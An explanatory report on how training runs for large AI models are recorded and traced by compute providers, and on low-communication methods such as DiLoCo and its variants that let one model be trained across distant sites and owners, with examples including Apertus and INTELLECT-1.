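# Training one AI model across many providers, and what it does to tracing who trained it

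## What a training run is and who keeps records of it

Training a large AI model keeps thousands of specialised processors busy for weeks or months. A training run has usually taken place at one site, on one company's machines, so that company's business records (who the customer was, how many machines they used, and for how long) covered the whole run. Regulators and researchers who want to know who is building powerful models have therefore looked to those records. Newer methods let distant machines with different owners train a single model over ordinary network links, so each owner has records of only part of the run. How much anyone can learn from these partial records depends on how training works and who normally records what.

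### How training works

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers in it, its weights. It takes in text and puts out probabilities for the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training begins with random weights and repeats one cycle a great many times:

1. The machines take a batch, a small slice of the training text.
2. They run the batch through the model and measure how far its predictions miss the text that actually follows (the forward pass).
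3. They work back through the function to get the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly (the backward pass).
4. They move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. This is the update, and the next batch meets the new weights.

A training run is the whole computation that produces one model's weights, wherever its parts take place.

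No single processor could finish a training run for a large model in useful time. Two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released an open language model called Apertus in September 2025. *Apertus* (2025), its technical report, puts the main run for the largest version at around 6 million GPU-hours. A GPU is the usual kind of processor for this work, and one GPU would have needed almost 700 years. The model's 70 billion weights, with the extra numbers that training stores alongside them, also wouldn't fit in one GPU's memory.

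The commonest way to share the work is data parallelism. Several groups of processors each hold a full copy of the model, a replica, and each replica takes its own share of the batch. If K replicas take equal shares, and replica k computes the gradient gₖ on its share, then the average

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

is the gradient that one enormous machine would have computed on the whole batch. Every replica applies the same g, so all of them hold identical weights when the next batch arrives. The cost is the exchange: at every step the replicas have to combine sets of numbers as large as the model itself, and the fast ones wait for the slowest. A step takes about a second in the runs that Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, describe, which is why AI data centres have such fast internal links. Low-communication training, in which replicas exchange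 updates rarely or in compressed form, relaxes exactly this demand.

A replica of a large model is spread over many GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications among neighbouring GPUs, and pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers to different groups of GPUs. The Apertus team always split tensors across four GPUs, because each machine had four, and adjusted the other settings to suit whatever hardware was free.

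### How large a run is

The size of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations on real numbers, or FLOP. For most language models a short formula gets close:

size ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 operations. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts the backward pass at about twice the forward pass, which adds about 4 more, for a total of about 6. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its developers' more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 7% higher.

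The 6 is a rule of thumb. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training, gives an empirical range of 5 to 8. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. For example, *UberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large as having 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, so using the larger figure would overstate the run's computation about thirtyfold. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, takes more computation per token because the machines must first generate the answers and often run them through a second, reference model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts the total at about 10 operations per parameter per token when the reference model is the same size as the one being trained.

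All this presupposes somebody who knows the parameter and token counts. The organiser (the party that decides what to train, supplies the code and collects the weights) does; the company that owns the machines often does not. It can work from the hardware side:

size ≈ processors × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak that the job achieves, and it is the least certain part of the estimate. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report that applies both methods, gives the example of a small stage that ran for 10,674 seconds on 16 Nvidia B200 processors. With a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the estimate is 1.15 × 10²⁰ FLOP. For its large model, the same developer used the utilisation measured on a smaller one, which gave an estimate 2.2 times higher than 30% would have. Across a wider set of models,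 *Training compute thresholds*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference is tolerable when the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but less so for a run close to one of them.

### Who touches a run

A training run also involves a compute provider, the company that rents out or hosts the machines. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) defines a compute provider as any entity that gives access to computing power, which can include companies that use their own. The organiser may instead rent from a reseller that buys capacity from a provider. The provider's customer records may then show only the reseller.

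The chip seller knows who bought the processors but little about what happened to them afterwards. Egan and Heim emphasize that a seller can no longer see or control a chip once it is exported, while a cloud provider can still see how much computing each customer uses and can cut off their access. Network operators carry the data between sites and can observe its volume and endpoints. Volunteers who lend their own machines to a shared run need not keep any business records.

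Provider records are most useful as evidence when someone other than the organiser keeps them, but some organisers own their data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that the organiser and provider are then essentially the same entity, with an incentive to collude, and suggests whistleblower schemes or direct inspection.

### What providers record

Tracing a run means establishing whether it took place, how large it was, and who directed it. These are separate questions, and a good answer to the second can be mistaken for progress on the third, so it helps to match each question to the records that bear on it. Heim and colleagues sorted those records into five classes, using the privacy policies of large and small providers and conversations with them.

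| Class of record | Examples | Does the provider collect it? | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and billing details | Names, billing address, card data, IP addresses, times of access | Routinely | Who directed the run |
| Hardware reserved, and for how long | Type and number of processors, hours of use | Routinely | How large it was; a first hint of whether it took place |
| Cluster-level traffic and energy | Power draw, data passing between machines | Routinely, for maintenance | Whether it took place; how large it was |
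| Processor-level use | Activity of the processor's cores, memory traffic | Possible with existing tools; some providers do | Whether it took place; how large it was |
| Code and data | Training program, dataset, settings | Not normally | Whether it took place and how large it was, in detail |

The last row reflects how the services are designed. Providers typically cannot keep or inspect a customer's code and data, and their contracts say they will not look without permission unless they need to do so to keep the cluster working or comply with the law. Processor-level records are harder to get when a customer rents a bare machine and runs all the software on it.

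Only the first class of records bears directly on who directed a run, and it is the least reliable of those routinely kept. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of it, though they can hardly alter the processor count and hours on their bill. In 2023, as Egan and Heim noted, American cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before providing access to advanced AI hardware; legal requirements now vary by country. Even accurate records identify only the account holder, which may be a subsidiary or a front. Identifying the organiser then requires tracing who ultimately owns or controls that company, as banks do for risky clients. Technical records can't replace this work, because a power trace looks the same whoever ordered the job.

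Routine records are more useful for estimating a run's size than for answering other questions about it, but the estimate is limited. Providers bill by the processor-hour, and processor-hours can be converted into operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations takes around 60,000 Nvidia H100 processors for 90 days at 34% utilisation, and very few customers rent on that scale. But reserved hours give only an upper limit. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the Swiss model's successor, shows how far that limit can exceed the logged training. The project received an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours, and the logged training segments add up to roughly 2 million. The smaller figure leaves out later training stages, evaluation and trial runs, among other things, and someone with only the allocation figure could have overstated the logged training by a factor of four or five.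 Processor-level measurements give a lower, more accurate estimate, though they too include operations unrelated to the run.

Detecting a training run is a problem of workload classification, which means inferring from measurements whether a job is training, inference (using a finished model) or something else. The crudest test is the size and length of the reservation, since a customer who takes tens of thousands of linked AI processors for months is probably training something. Heim and colleagues expect large training jobs to show nearly constant processor use, regular patterns of traffic between machines, and little traffic with the outside.

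Recent experiments suggest that fairly modest measurements are enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters built into Nvidia GPUs once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, without slowing the job or seeing any code. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a fast current probe clamped onto a single GPU's power supply instead of software, and separated training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson and colleagues used the power draw of a whole facility. Each training step has a high-power computing phase and a lower-power phase while processors exchange gradients, so the facility's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Their method detected at least 96%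 of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

These figures should be treated with some caution. The facility result comes from simulated power data, and the meter detects a rhythm in power use, so other loads with a similar cycle also trigger it. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training runs, which would mean about 300 false alarms a day for a cloud with 10,000 such jobs a day. A provider would presumably check only its largest customers, where the numbers are manageable. Ansari (2026) surveys 20 monitoring and control mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and reasonably concludes that billing records and provider metadata are deployable today, workload classification is deployable where the customer cooperates, and tamper-resistant counters on the chip still need research.

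### One customer, one provider, one cluster

The Apertus run is an example of tracing when training is not split across providers. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the run largely from the provider's side. The customer was the Swiss AI Initiative, the provider was CSCS, and the cluster was Alps, a supercomputer with 10,752 GPUs of the type used in the run. The largest model used up to 4,096 of them over roughly three months.

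CSCS knew who its customer was without having to infer it. It managed the jobs with Slurm, a common program that assigns machines to users for set periods, so it could see which machines the project held and when. Its storage held the training data, about 63 terabytes in some 2,800 files. The customer brought its own software, packed in containers, and the scripts that launched the training. A commercial cloud provider would not normally have looked inside either, but CSCS engineers helped repair and speed up a component of the model, so they knew far more about its design than they could have learned from the usual records.

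Internet service providers elsewhere also noticed activity from the site. When project members used it to crawl the web, the providers raised alerts because the traffic resembled an attack. They could see many requests coming from CSCS addresses, but this traffic came from data collection, and they could not learn anything from it about the training run or its size.

Even this undivided run appeared in the logs as a series of separate jobs. The launch scripts saved a copy of the model's state shortly before each allocation expired and resumed from it in the next. The jobs were easy to link because they came from one project on one system. Heim and colleagues judge that the same is more or less true when a run is spread over several of a single provider's data centres, because the provider can still compare the customer's records from every site.

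## How one model is trained over slow links

Several providers can share a training run only if ordinary network links can carry the data their replicas exchange, and conventional data parallelism needs far more bandwidth than those links offer. In a hypothetical run, the model has 10 billion parameters, and each site has a 1 Gbps connection (a billion bits per second) and needs 20 seconds of computing per step. At 32 bits per parameter, each site's gradient is 320 billion bits and takes 320 seconds to upload. The site's processors are therefore idle for 320 of every 340 seconds, or 94% of the time.

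A site can cut the waiting by uploading less often and using fewer bits for each number. If it sends an 8-bit update once every 100 steps, the upload takes 80 seconds after 2,000 seconds of computing, so the site waits about 4% of the time. Most of the gain comes from uploading less often. The site would wait 14% of the time with 32-bit updates every 100 steps, but 80% of the time with 8-bit updates at every step.

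This example counts one upload and leaves out the download. In a ring exchange, a common way for n sites to average their updates, each site sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the update. That equals the size of the update for two sites and 1.75 times its size for eight, so with eight sites the waiting would rise from 4% to about 6.5% of the total time. Faster sites also spend a larger share of their time waiting. If each site had ten times as many processors, a step would take 2 seconds, and the same 80-second upload would take up 29% of the total. The network is therefore fast enough if replicas can go a hundred steps without contact and still end up as one good model.

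### DiLoCo step by step

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described the method on which most later work builds. They were at Google DeepMind, and the name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training. It has an inner loop, in which each replica trains alone, and an outer loop, which brings the replicas back together:

1. Copy. The organiser starts with one set of weights, θ, and sends a copy to each of K replicas. Each replica also gets its own share of the training data.
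2. Inner steps. Each replica trains on its own data for H steps without contacting the others. It uses AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square and uses them to set how far that weight moves. Replica k ends with weights θₖ.
3. Pseudo-gradient. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the old ones: Δₖ = θ − θₖ.
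4. Averaging. The replicas combine their results: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K) / K.
5. Outer update. An optimiser called Nesterov momentum applies Δ to the old shared weights. It keeps a velocity v, which is a fading sum of past updates: v ← μv + Δ, and then θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv). Here μ sets how slowly old updates fade, and η is the outer learning rate.
6. Repeat. Every replica takes the new θ and begins another H steps.

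Step 3 subtracts the replicas' new weights from the old shared weights so that Δ can be used like a gradient. Subtracting Δ from the shared weights then moves them towards the replicas' new weights. But Δ is the change over many training steps, and in general it isn't the gradient of any function. DiLoCo's use of Δ as a gradient is supported more by experiment than by theory.

Suppose one weight starts a round at 1.00 and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, and their average is 0.08. Plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92. With μ = 0.9 and η = 0.4, which are typical values in Google's later tests, the first outer update moves it only to about 0.94. If later rounds keep moving the weight in the same direction, v grows and the outer steps become up to four times as long as with plain averaging.

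DiLoCo reduces to ordinary data parallelism if H is 1 and both loops take plain gradient steps. With a larger H, the replicas' weights differ for most of the run and match only at each synchronisation. Within its replica, each site still works like a small conventional cluster, using ordinary data parallelism and tensor parallelism over its fast internal links.

Federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2017, is more similar to DiLoCo. It trains on data scattered over many devices, such as phones. Each device trains for a while on its own data, and a server averages the resulting weights. This is equivalent to setting μ to 0 and η to 1 in step 5, an outer update that Douillard and colleagues found performed poorly for language models. DiLoCo also replaces the simple inner optimiser with AdamW, and each replica keeps its AdamW averages from one round to the next. All replicas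 take part in every round, whereas federated systems usually use a sample of devices. The purpose differs too, since a DiLoCo organiser normally has all the data and distributes it.

In the 2023 DiLoCo experiments, the main model had 150 million parameters and trained on C4, a large collection of web text. The team trained it conventionally for 24,000 steps, then gave copies to eight workers, each of which did 128 rounds of 500 steps. The resulting model had a perplexity of 15.02 on unseen text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A conventional run with the same amount of data and computation reached 15.30, and its workers had to communicate 500 times as often. Another conventional run used the same amount of computation for eight times as many small, successive steps. It reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

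Changes to the training setup also had little effect on quality. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 cut communication to a twentieth and increased perplexity by only 2.9%. Starting from random weights instead of a partly trained model raised perplexity by about 0.1 points. Giving each worker a different kind of text led to about the same final quality as dividing the text randomly. But the largest model in these tests had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

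### Spreading out the exchange

DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic. Every replica sends all its weights at once, so the link sits idle for hours and then becomes a bottleneck. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changes this in three ways.

They cut the model into fragments of three layers each. Each fragment still synchronises once every H steps, but the fragments do so at different times. In the running example, an organiser could cut the 10-billion-parameter model into 20 equal fragments and send one every five steps. Uploads would then take 4 seconds out of every 100, and traffic would average only 40 million bits per second over the whole cycle.

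The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. A replica sends its fragment, continues for τ more steps, and merges the shared version into its own weights when it arrives:

fragment ← α × (local version) + (1 − α) × (shared version)

The shared version is slightly out of date by then, but delays of up to ten steps raised the loss (the prediction error that training is meant to reduce) by less than 0.2%. The team recommends a delay of no more than five steps, because longer delays saved little extra time.

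The last change was to send pseudo-gradients as 4-bit numbers, with one bit for the sign and three for the exponent. Each number records which way a weight moved and how far, to about the nearest power of two. The replicas still add up what they receive at full 32-bit precision.

With all three changes and two replicas, Douillard and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens. The model reached a loss of 2.45, the same as with conventional data parallelism, while the replicas exchanged 11 terabytes of data instead of 4,418. They estimated that training over a 1 Gbps link would take 8.75 hours, compared with 1,097 hours for data parallelism and 6.75 hours on a perfect network. The model scored slightly better than the data-parallel one on two question-answering tests and about two points worse on a third.

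### Sites that fail or run at different speeds

Even in the streaming version, all the replicas have to synchronise together. If one site fails or falls behind, the others wait for it, which is a serious weakness when sites belong to different companies or use different hardware. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, calls DiLoCo's synchronisation brittle for this reason and replaces exact averaging with gossip, in which replicas mix their weights approximately. Part of the mixing happens while training continues, and then training pauses for a shorter exchange that brings the replicas' weights closer together. In tests on models of up to about a billion parameters, this method kept processors busier than DiLoCo did, with some loss of training progress, depending on the settings.

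Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, went further and removed the common timetable. Their system has several independent replicas, which they call learners, and a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared weights. An exchange works as follows:

1. Each learner trains at its own pace and reports to the syncer how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed.
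2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits for a minimum number of learners, which was just one in most of the tests. If there is time to spare, it waits slightly longer so that more can take part.
3. It collects the fragment from the learners that have reported and gives each a weight equal to tokens × (tokens ÷ steps), so a learner that has processed more data counts for more. A missing learner gets a weight of zero.
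4. It applies the outer update and sends the new fragment to every connected learner, which overwrites its own copy and carries on.

A learner that is new or has been away for a long time copies the weights and AdamW averages from a healthy learner, so machines can join and leave during a run. In one test, the team started with four learners and intermittently raised the number to 16, which cut the training time by 38% for the same total computation. In another, the learners used two generations of Google's chips that ran at different speeds, and the model was about as good as when every learner waited for the slowest.

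The largest test used a model with 12 billion parameters. The team placed eight learners in four regions of the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and three in the West. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the work (Douillard, 2026), reports that the capacity between sites was 2–5 Gbps and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The researchers themselves call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a serious data-parallel run across regions would reserve much faster links. The more useful finding is that steps took about as long as they did with all eight learners in one data centre, because each exchange fitted within the time of a single computing step.

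The Decoupled DiLoCo team simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres, with one-second steps. They estimated that data parallelism would need 183 Gbps of network capacity to keep processors computing 90% of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3 Gbps, or 0.75 Gbps with 4-bit updates.

### Compressing the updates

The same team tested how far it could reduce the precision of each number, using a 2-billion-parameter model and simulated hardware failures. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by only 0.09%. At 2 bits the loss rose by 32%, and at 1 bit by 83%, which made the model useless. Simple rounding therefore seems to work only down to about 4 bits.

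Another way to compress an update is to send only its largest entries and treat the rest as zero. In the 10-billion-parameter example, sending 1% of the entries means sending 100 million numbers. Each might need 4 bits for its value and 34 bits to identify its weight, so the upload would shrink from 80 seconds to about 4. But Douillard and colleagues tried several ways of setting entries to zero in Streaming DiLoCo, and these hurt model quality significantly more than lower precision did.

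Error feedback reduces this kind of damage. Each replica keeps a running record, e, of everything that compression has made it leave out, and adds it to the next update before compressing again:

sent = compress(Δₖ + e)
e ← (Δₖ + e) − sent

Error feedback lets small but persistent changes get through, though late. For example, a weight's update might be 0.3 in every round, while the compressor can send only whole numbers and rounds down. Without error feedback, the replica sends zero every time and the weight never moves. With it, the replica keeps a running total of what it has not sent, which grows to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. In the fourth round the total reaches 1.2, so the replica sends 1 and keeps 0.2 for later.

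Error feedback requires each replica to store one more number per weight, and if a replica leaves the run, whatever its record still contains is lost. DiLoCo already uses more memory than data parallelism, which stores three numbers for each weight (the weight itself and two AdamW averages). DiLoCo stores five, because it adds the old shared weight and the outer velocity. An organiser can move much of this extra data to cheaper memory, since the processors need it only during synchronisation. SparseLoCo, a DiLoCo variant from 2025, combines sparse updates with error feedback, and the organisers of the Covenant-72B run used it.

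### Splitting a model's layers between sites

All the methods so far need every site to hold a complete replica of the model, but a site with only a few GPUs may not have enough memory for one. The organiser can instead use pipeline parallelism between sites, so that each site holds only some of the layers. Each site sends its layers' output to the next site, and on the backward pass the gradients for that output are sent back.

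The traffic between sites in a pipeline depends on the number of tokens and the width of the layers, not on the number of weights. If a batch has a million tokens and each layer puts out 4,096 numbers per token at 16 bits each, a site must send about 66 billion bits forward at every step. Over a 1 Gbps link, that takes 66 seconds, and the backward pass sends the same amount back. A DiLoCo replica can put off its exchange for a hundred steps, but the next site in a pipeline can't start on a batch until the data arrive. Engineers can hide some of the delay by splitting the batch into small pieces so that several sites work at once. They can also compress the data, but the amount per step remains large.

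Wider layers make slow links less of a problem. Doubling a layer's width doubles the number of outputs for each token but roughly quadruples the computing needed to produce them, so the links have more time to carry each bit. In 2023, Ryabinin and colleagues, who work on training over unreliable networks, called this the square-cube law of distributed training. One missing site can break a whole pipeline, so their system keeps the same layers on several machines and sends work around any that fail. An organiser can also build each replica from a pipeline of nearby sites and use DiLoCo to synchronise distant replicas.

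### Why reinforcement learning divides more easily

In pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, every machine computes updates to the same weights. In reinforcement learning, some machines generate answers, others score them, and a central group, the trainer, updates the weights. A machine that generates answers needs a recent copy of the weights but doesn't have to exchange gradients. It also doesn't need to store the AdamW averages, so it can be much smaller.

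Far more data therefore goes out than comes back. In the 10-billion-parameter example, sending out new weights at 8 bits each takes 80 seconds over a 1 Gbps link. Returning a million tokens of answers takes less than a tenth of a second, because each token and its probability together take up 8 bytes, for a total of 64 million bits.

The remaining difficulty is that the weights may change while a distant machine is still writing its answers. Asynchronous reinforcement learning accepts this. The machines go on generating with weights that are a few updates old, and the trainer corrects for the difference by comparing how likely each token was under the old weights with how likely it is under the current ones:

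ratio = probability under current weights ÷ probability under the weights that generated it

The trainer scales each token's contribution to the update according to this ratio, usually with a cap so that a few unusual tokens can't dominate. If the model weights that produced an answer are too old, the correction becomes unreliable and the trainer discards the answer. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 training run on contributed machines, divided the work this way.

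Only some of the computation can be moved to distant machines this easily. The earlier estimate for reinforcement learning was roughly ten operations per parameter per token. About two of these go into generating the answer and two into running the reference model. The other six go into updating the model, which still requires a well-connected cluster or a method like DiLoCo. The distant machines' share of the work may be larger in practice, because trainers often discard answers that teach the model little, and because generating text one token at a time uses processors inefficiently.

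### The cost in model quality

Extra replicas can help or hurt, depending on what the experimenter holds constant. In the 2023 tests, perplexity improved from 16.23 with one replica to 15.02 with eight, but each replica added its own data and computation. Increasing the number from eight to 64 took eight times the computation and improved perplexity by only 0.06. These results don't show what happens when more replicas divide the same work, which an organiser with a fixed budget needs to know.

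Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of nine sizes, using the same total data for every method at a given size, and synchronised the replicas every 30 steps. They searched extensively for each method's best settings on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, then used those results to predict settings for the two largest sizes. The percentages below give the change in loss compared with conventional data parallelism, so a plus sign means a worse model.

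| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

More replicas generally meant a worse model, and the penalty shrank as the models grew. But even a small percentage increase in loss can correspond to a fair amount of wasted computation. According to the trend that Charles and colleagues fitted to their conventional runs, a model about 11% smaller would have had a loss 1.1% higher. Since they increased the data in proportion to the model, that smaller model would have needed about a fifth less computation. On this rough conversion, the eight-replica run at 2.4 billion parameters wasted about 20% of its computation, and the four-replica run at 10 billion wasted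 about 6%.

In the single-replica column, DiLoCo beat data parallelism even though there was nothing to synchronise, because the outer momentum step is useful in itself. Part of DiLoCo's good results therefore comes from a better optimiser, which an organiser with one large data centre could also use. At 2.4 billion parameters, the eight-replica penalty is about 1.5% when measured against one-replica DiLoCo, compared with 1.1% when measured against data parallelism.

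Charles and colleagues also fitted a single formula that predicts loss from model size and the number of replicas. In this formula, each doubling of the replicas raises the loss by about 0.8%. It is probably too simple, because it gives the same percentage penalty at every model size. A formula that let the benefit of size depend on the number of replicas better predicted results the team had held back. Synchronising less often also raised the loss, though again by less in larger models.

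The penalty may be partly due to the directions of the replicas' pseudo-gradients, which the Decoupled DiLoCo team found to be almost unrelated. When K pseudo-gradients of equal length point in unrelated directions, their average is shorter by a factor of √K, so with 16 replicas the shared update is only a quarter as long as each replica's own. To counter this, the team averaged the lengths and directions separately and then recombined them. With 16 replicas, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6, but 16 replicas still did slightly worse overall than eight.

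With eight learners, the team found little or no loss of quality. At 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 68.0 on text and 55.3 on images, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for data parallelism. After further training of a 5-billion-parameter model, Decoupled DiLoCo scored lower than data parallelism on a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) but much higher in mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). Such large differences in both directions suggest that the tests are too noisy to measure small differences reliably. However, Acker and colleagues reported in 2025 that their version of DiLoCo performed worse than data parallelism, and that later training didn't close the gap.

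There is much less evidence for larger runs. The 12-billion-parameter test across four regions measured speed, and the team compared quality only up to 9 billion parameters. Its largest matched comparison by computation was a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. That took 3 × 10²² FLOP by the 6 × parameters × tokens formula, less than one two-hundredth of the main Apertus run. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B show that outside groups can complete larger split runs, but measuring the quality penalty at those sizes would require a second, conventional run with the same model and data, which is expensive.

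Large numbers of replicas are also poorly tested. Charles and colleagues tested at most eight, on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. The 64-replica test used a model of 150 million parameters and let the total computation grow. An organiser who wanted to divide a large run among dozens of small sites would have to extrapolate from these results in both model size and number of replicas.

Google also owned all the machines in its experiments. Its researchers simulated chips that failed or ran slowly, but they had no reason to test what happens when participants deliberately send false updates. Plain averaging doesn't protect against false updates, so an organiser who accepts machines from strangers has to add a way to check their work.

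## Who has split a run, and among whom

Google's DiLoCo experiments divided runs between places but not between companies. Other organisers have trained models on machines with dozens of owners, some of whom they probably couldn't name. Runs at distant sites fall into four arrangements, which people often confuse:

| Arrangement | Who owns the machines | How a machine joins | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
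| One owner, several sites | One company | The owner assigns it | Google's 12-billion-parameter test in four US regions |
| One organiser, several providers | Two or more compute providers | The organiser rents it | No well-documented case |
| Several known partners | Each partner | The organiser approves the partner | INTELLECT-1 |
| Open contribution | Volunteers or paid strangers | Anyone can connect a machine that passes certain checks | Covenant-72B |

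Each owner keeps its own records, so a run split among more owners leaves more separate sets of records. An organiser who approves each partner can say who took part, while one who lets any machine join may know only an account and an internet address for each participant.

### Distributed and decentralised training

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue for separating two terms that policy debates often treat as the same. In their terms, distributed training combines physically distant pools of machines under a central coordinator, while decentralised training uses machines that a community contributes, without a central coordinator.

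The motives differ too. Large companies turn to distributed training because they struggle to get enough electricity at a single site, while the start-ups behind decentralised training want an alternative to those companies' models. A government that wanted to stop a distributed run could send an order to the company coordinating it, but a fully decentralised run might have nobody who could carry the order out.

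Kryś and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a grid that sorts training runs by how many parties contributed machines and how many places the machines were in. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had one party and one place. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had one party and several places, and INTELLECT-1 had many of both. The fourth cell, for many parties in one place, has a question mark because Kryś and colleagues treat that case as hypothetical.

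The definition depends on who controls a run, while the grid counts only parties and places, so they can classify the same run differently. For example, one company can direct a run that has thirty contributors. A run on capacity rented from several clouds is distributed training under the definition, because one organiser coordinates it. But no provider has records of the whole run, so tracing it is more like tracing a decentralised run than one split between a company's own two data centres.

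Other researchers use the words differently. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of the field, calls both kinds "decentralized" and divides them into organisational and community-driven training. Its example of organisational training is Meta's Llama 3, which used 16,000 GPUs. Calling a run decentralised therefore doesn't establish who supplied the machines or who made the decisions.

### One owner, several sites

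Large companies probably have the most experience with training at several sites, but they publish the least about it. Kryś and colleagues list GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models whose developers combined several data centres, and note that the distances between the centres are not public. A reference page on large computing systems, *multicluster training*, also records that OpenAI confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the model's parameter count, the number of training tokens or the speed of the links between clusters.

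OpenAI said it trained GPT-4.5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the organiser was a customer, not the owner of the machines. The machines apparently all belonged to one provider, whose records should cover every site. The sites may also have been fairly close together. A paper on power use that OpenAI co-wrote describes large jobs that occupy several data centres on the same electricity grid, though the passage isn't specifically about GPT-4.5.

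Google has a cluster of neighbouring data centres in the American Midwest. SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm, described three sites around Omaha and Council Bluffs that are about 15 miles from each other, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. It expected the four to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. This forecast of capacity doesn't establish that Google trained any particular model there.

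Nvidia has tested a much longer distance. It ran training for Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in one data centre, then repeated the test across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. Its software split the traffic between the sites into chunks and sent them while the processors were computing. Large companies can also lease unused fibre-optic cable between their sites. With links that fast, they may not need DiLoCo, so a search for the long gaps between DiLoCo exchanges could miss their runs.

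### One organiser, several providers

An organiser could rent machines from two or more cloud providers and use them together in one run. Kryś and colleagues discuss this mainly as compute structuring, in which an organiser divides a run so that no part of it triggers a reporting duty. The organiser could also have ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of free GPUs at any one provider or a better price at another.

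Public examples of one organiser splitting a run across several providers are hard to find. A company that trains models commercially has little reason to publish a list of its suppliers, and an organiser trying to avoid a reporting duty has even less, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that nobody does it. The methods used in runs with many partners would work just as well, since a replica trains the same way whoever pays for the machine. Coordination would be easier, because the organiser could choose identical hardware and wouldn't have to worry about false updates from strangers.

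### Runs among known partners

The start-up Prime Intellect organised the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, 2024). It was trained on 1 trillion tokens over 42 days in October and November 2024. Thirty contributors, including individuals and companies such as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, supplied machines with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each. The run began with four machines and used at most 14 at once, or 112 GPUs. The machines were in up to eight data centres in five countries across North America, Europe and Asia.

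INTELLECT-1's 14 machines were in at most eight data centres, so some machines must have shared a site. If those machines came from different contributors, part of the run belonged in the corner of the grid that Kryś and colleagues marked as hypothetical. An individual who sponsored a machine with eight H100s may have rented it, so the thirty contributors were not necessarily thirty owners.

The links between machines carried between 500 Mbps and 4 Gbps. Each machine trained alone for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, before exchanging 8-bit updates with the others. How long the exchange took depended heavily on distance:

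| Location of the machines | Median exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States only | 103 seconds | 96% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 86% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83% |

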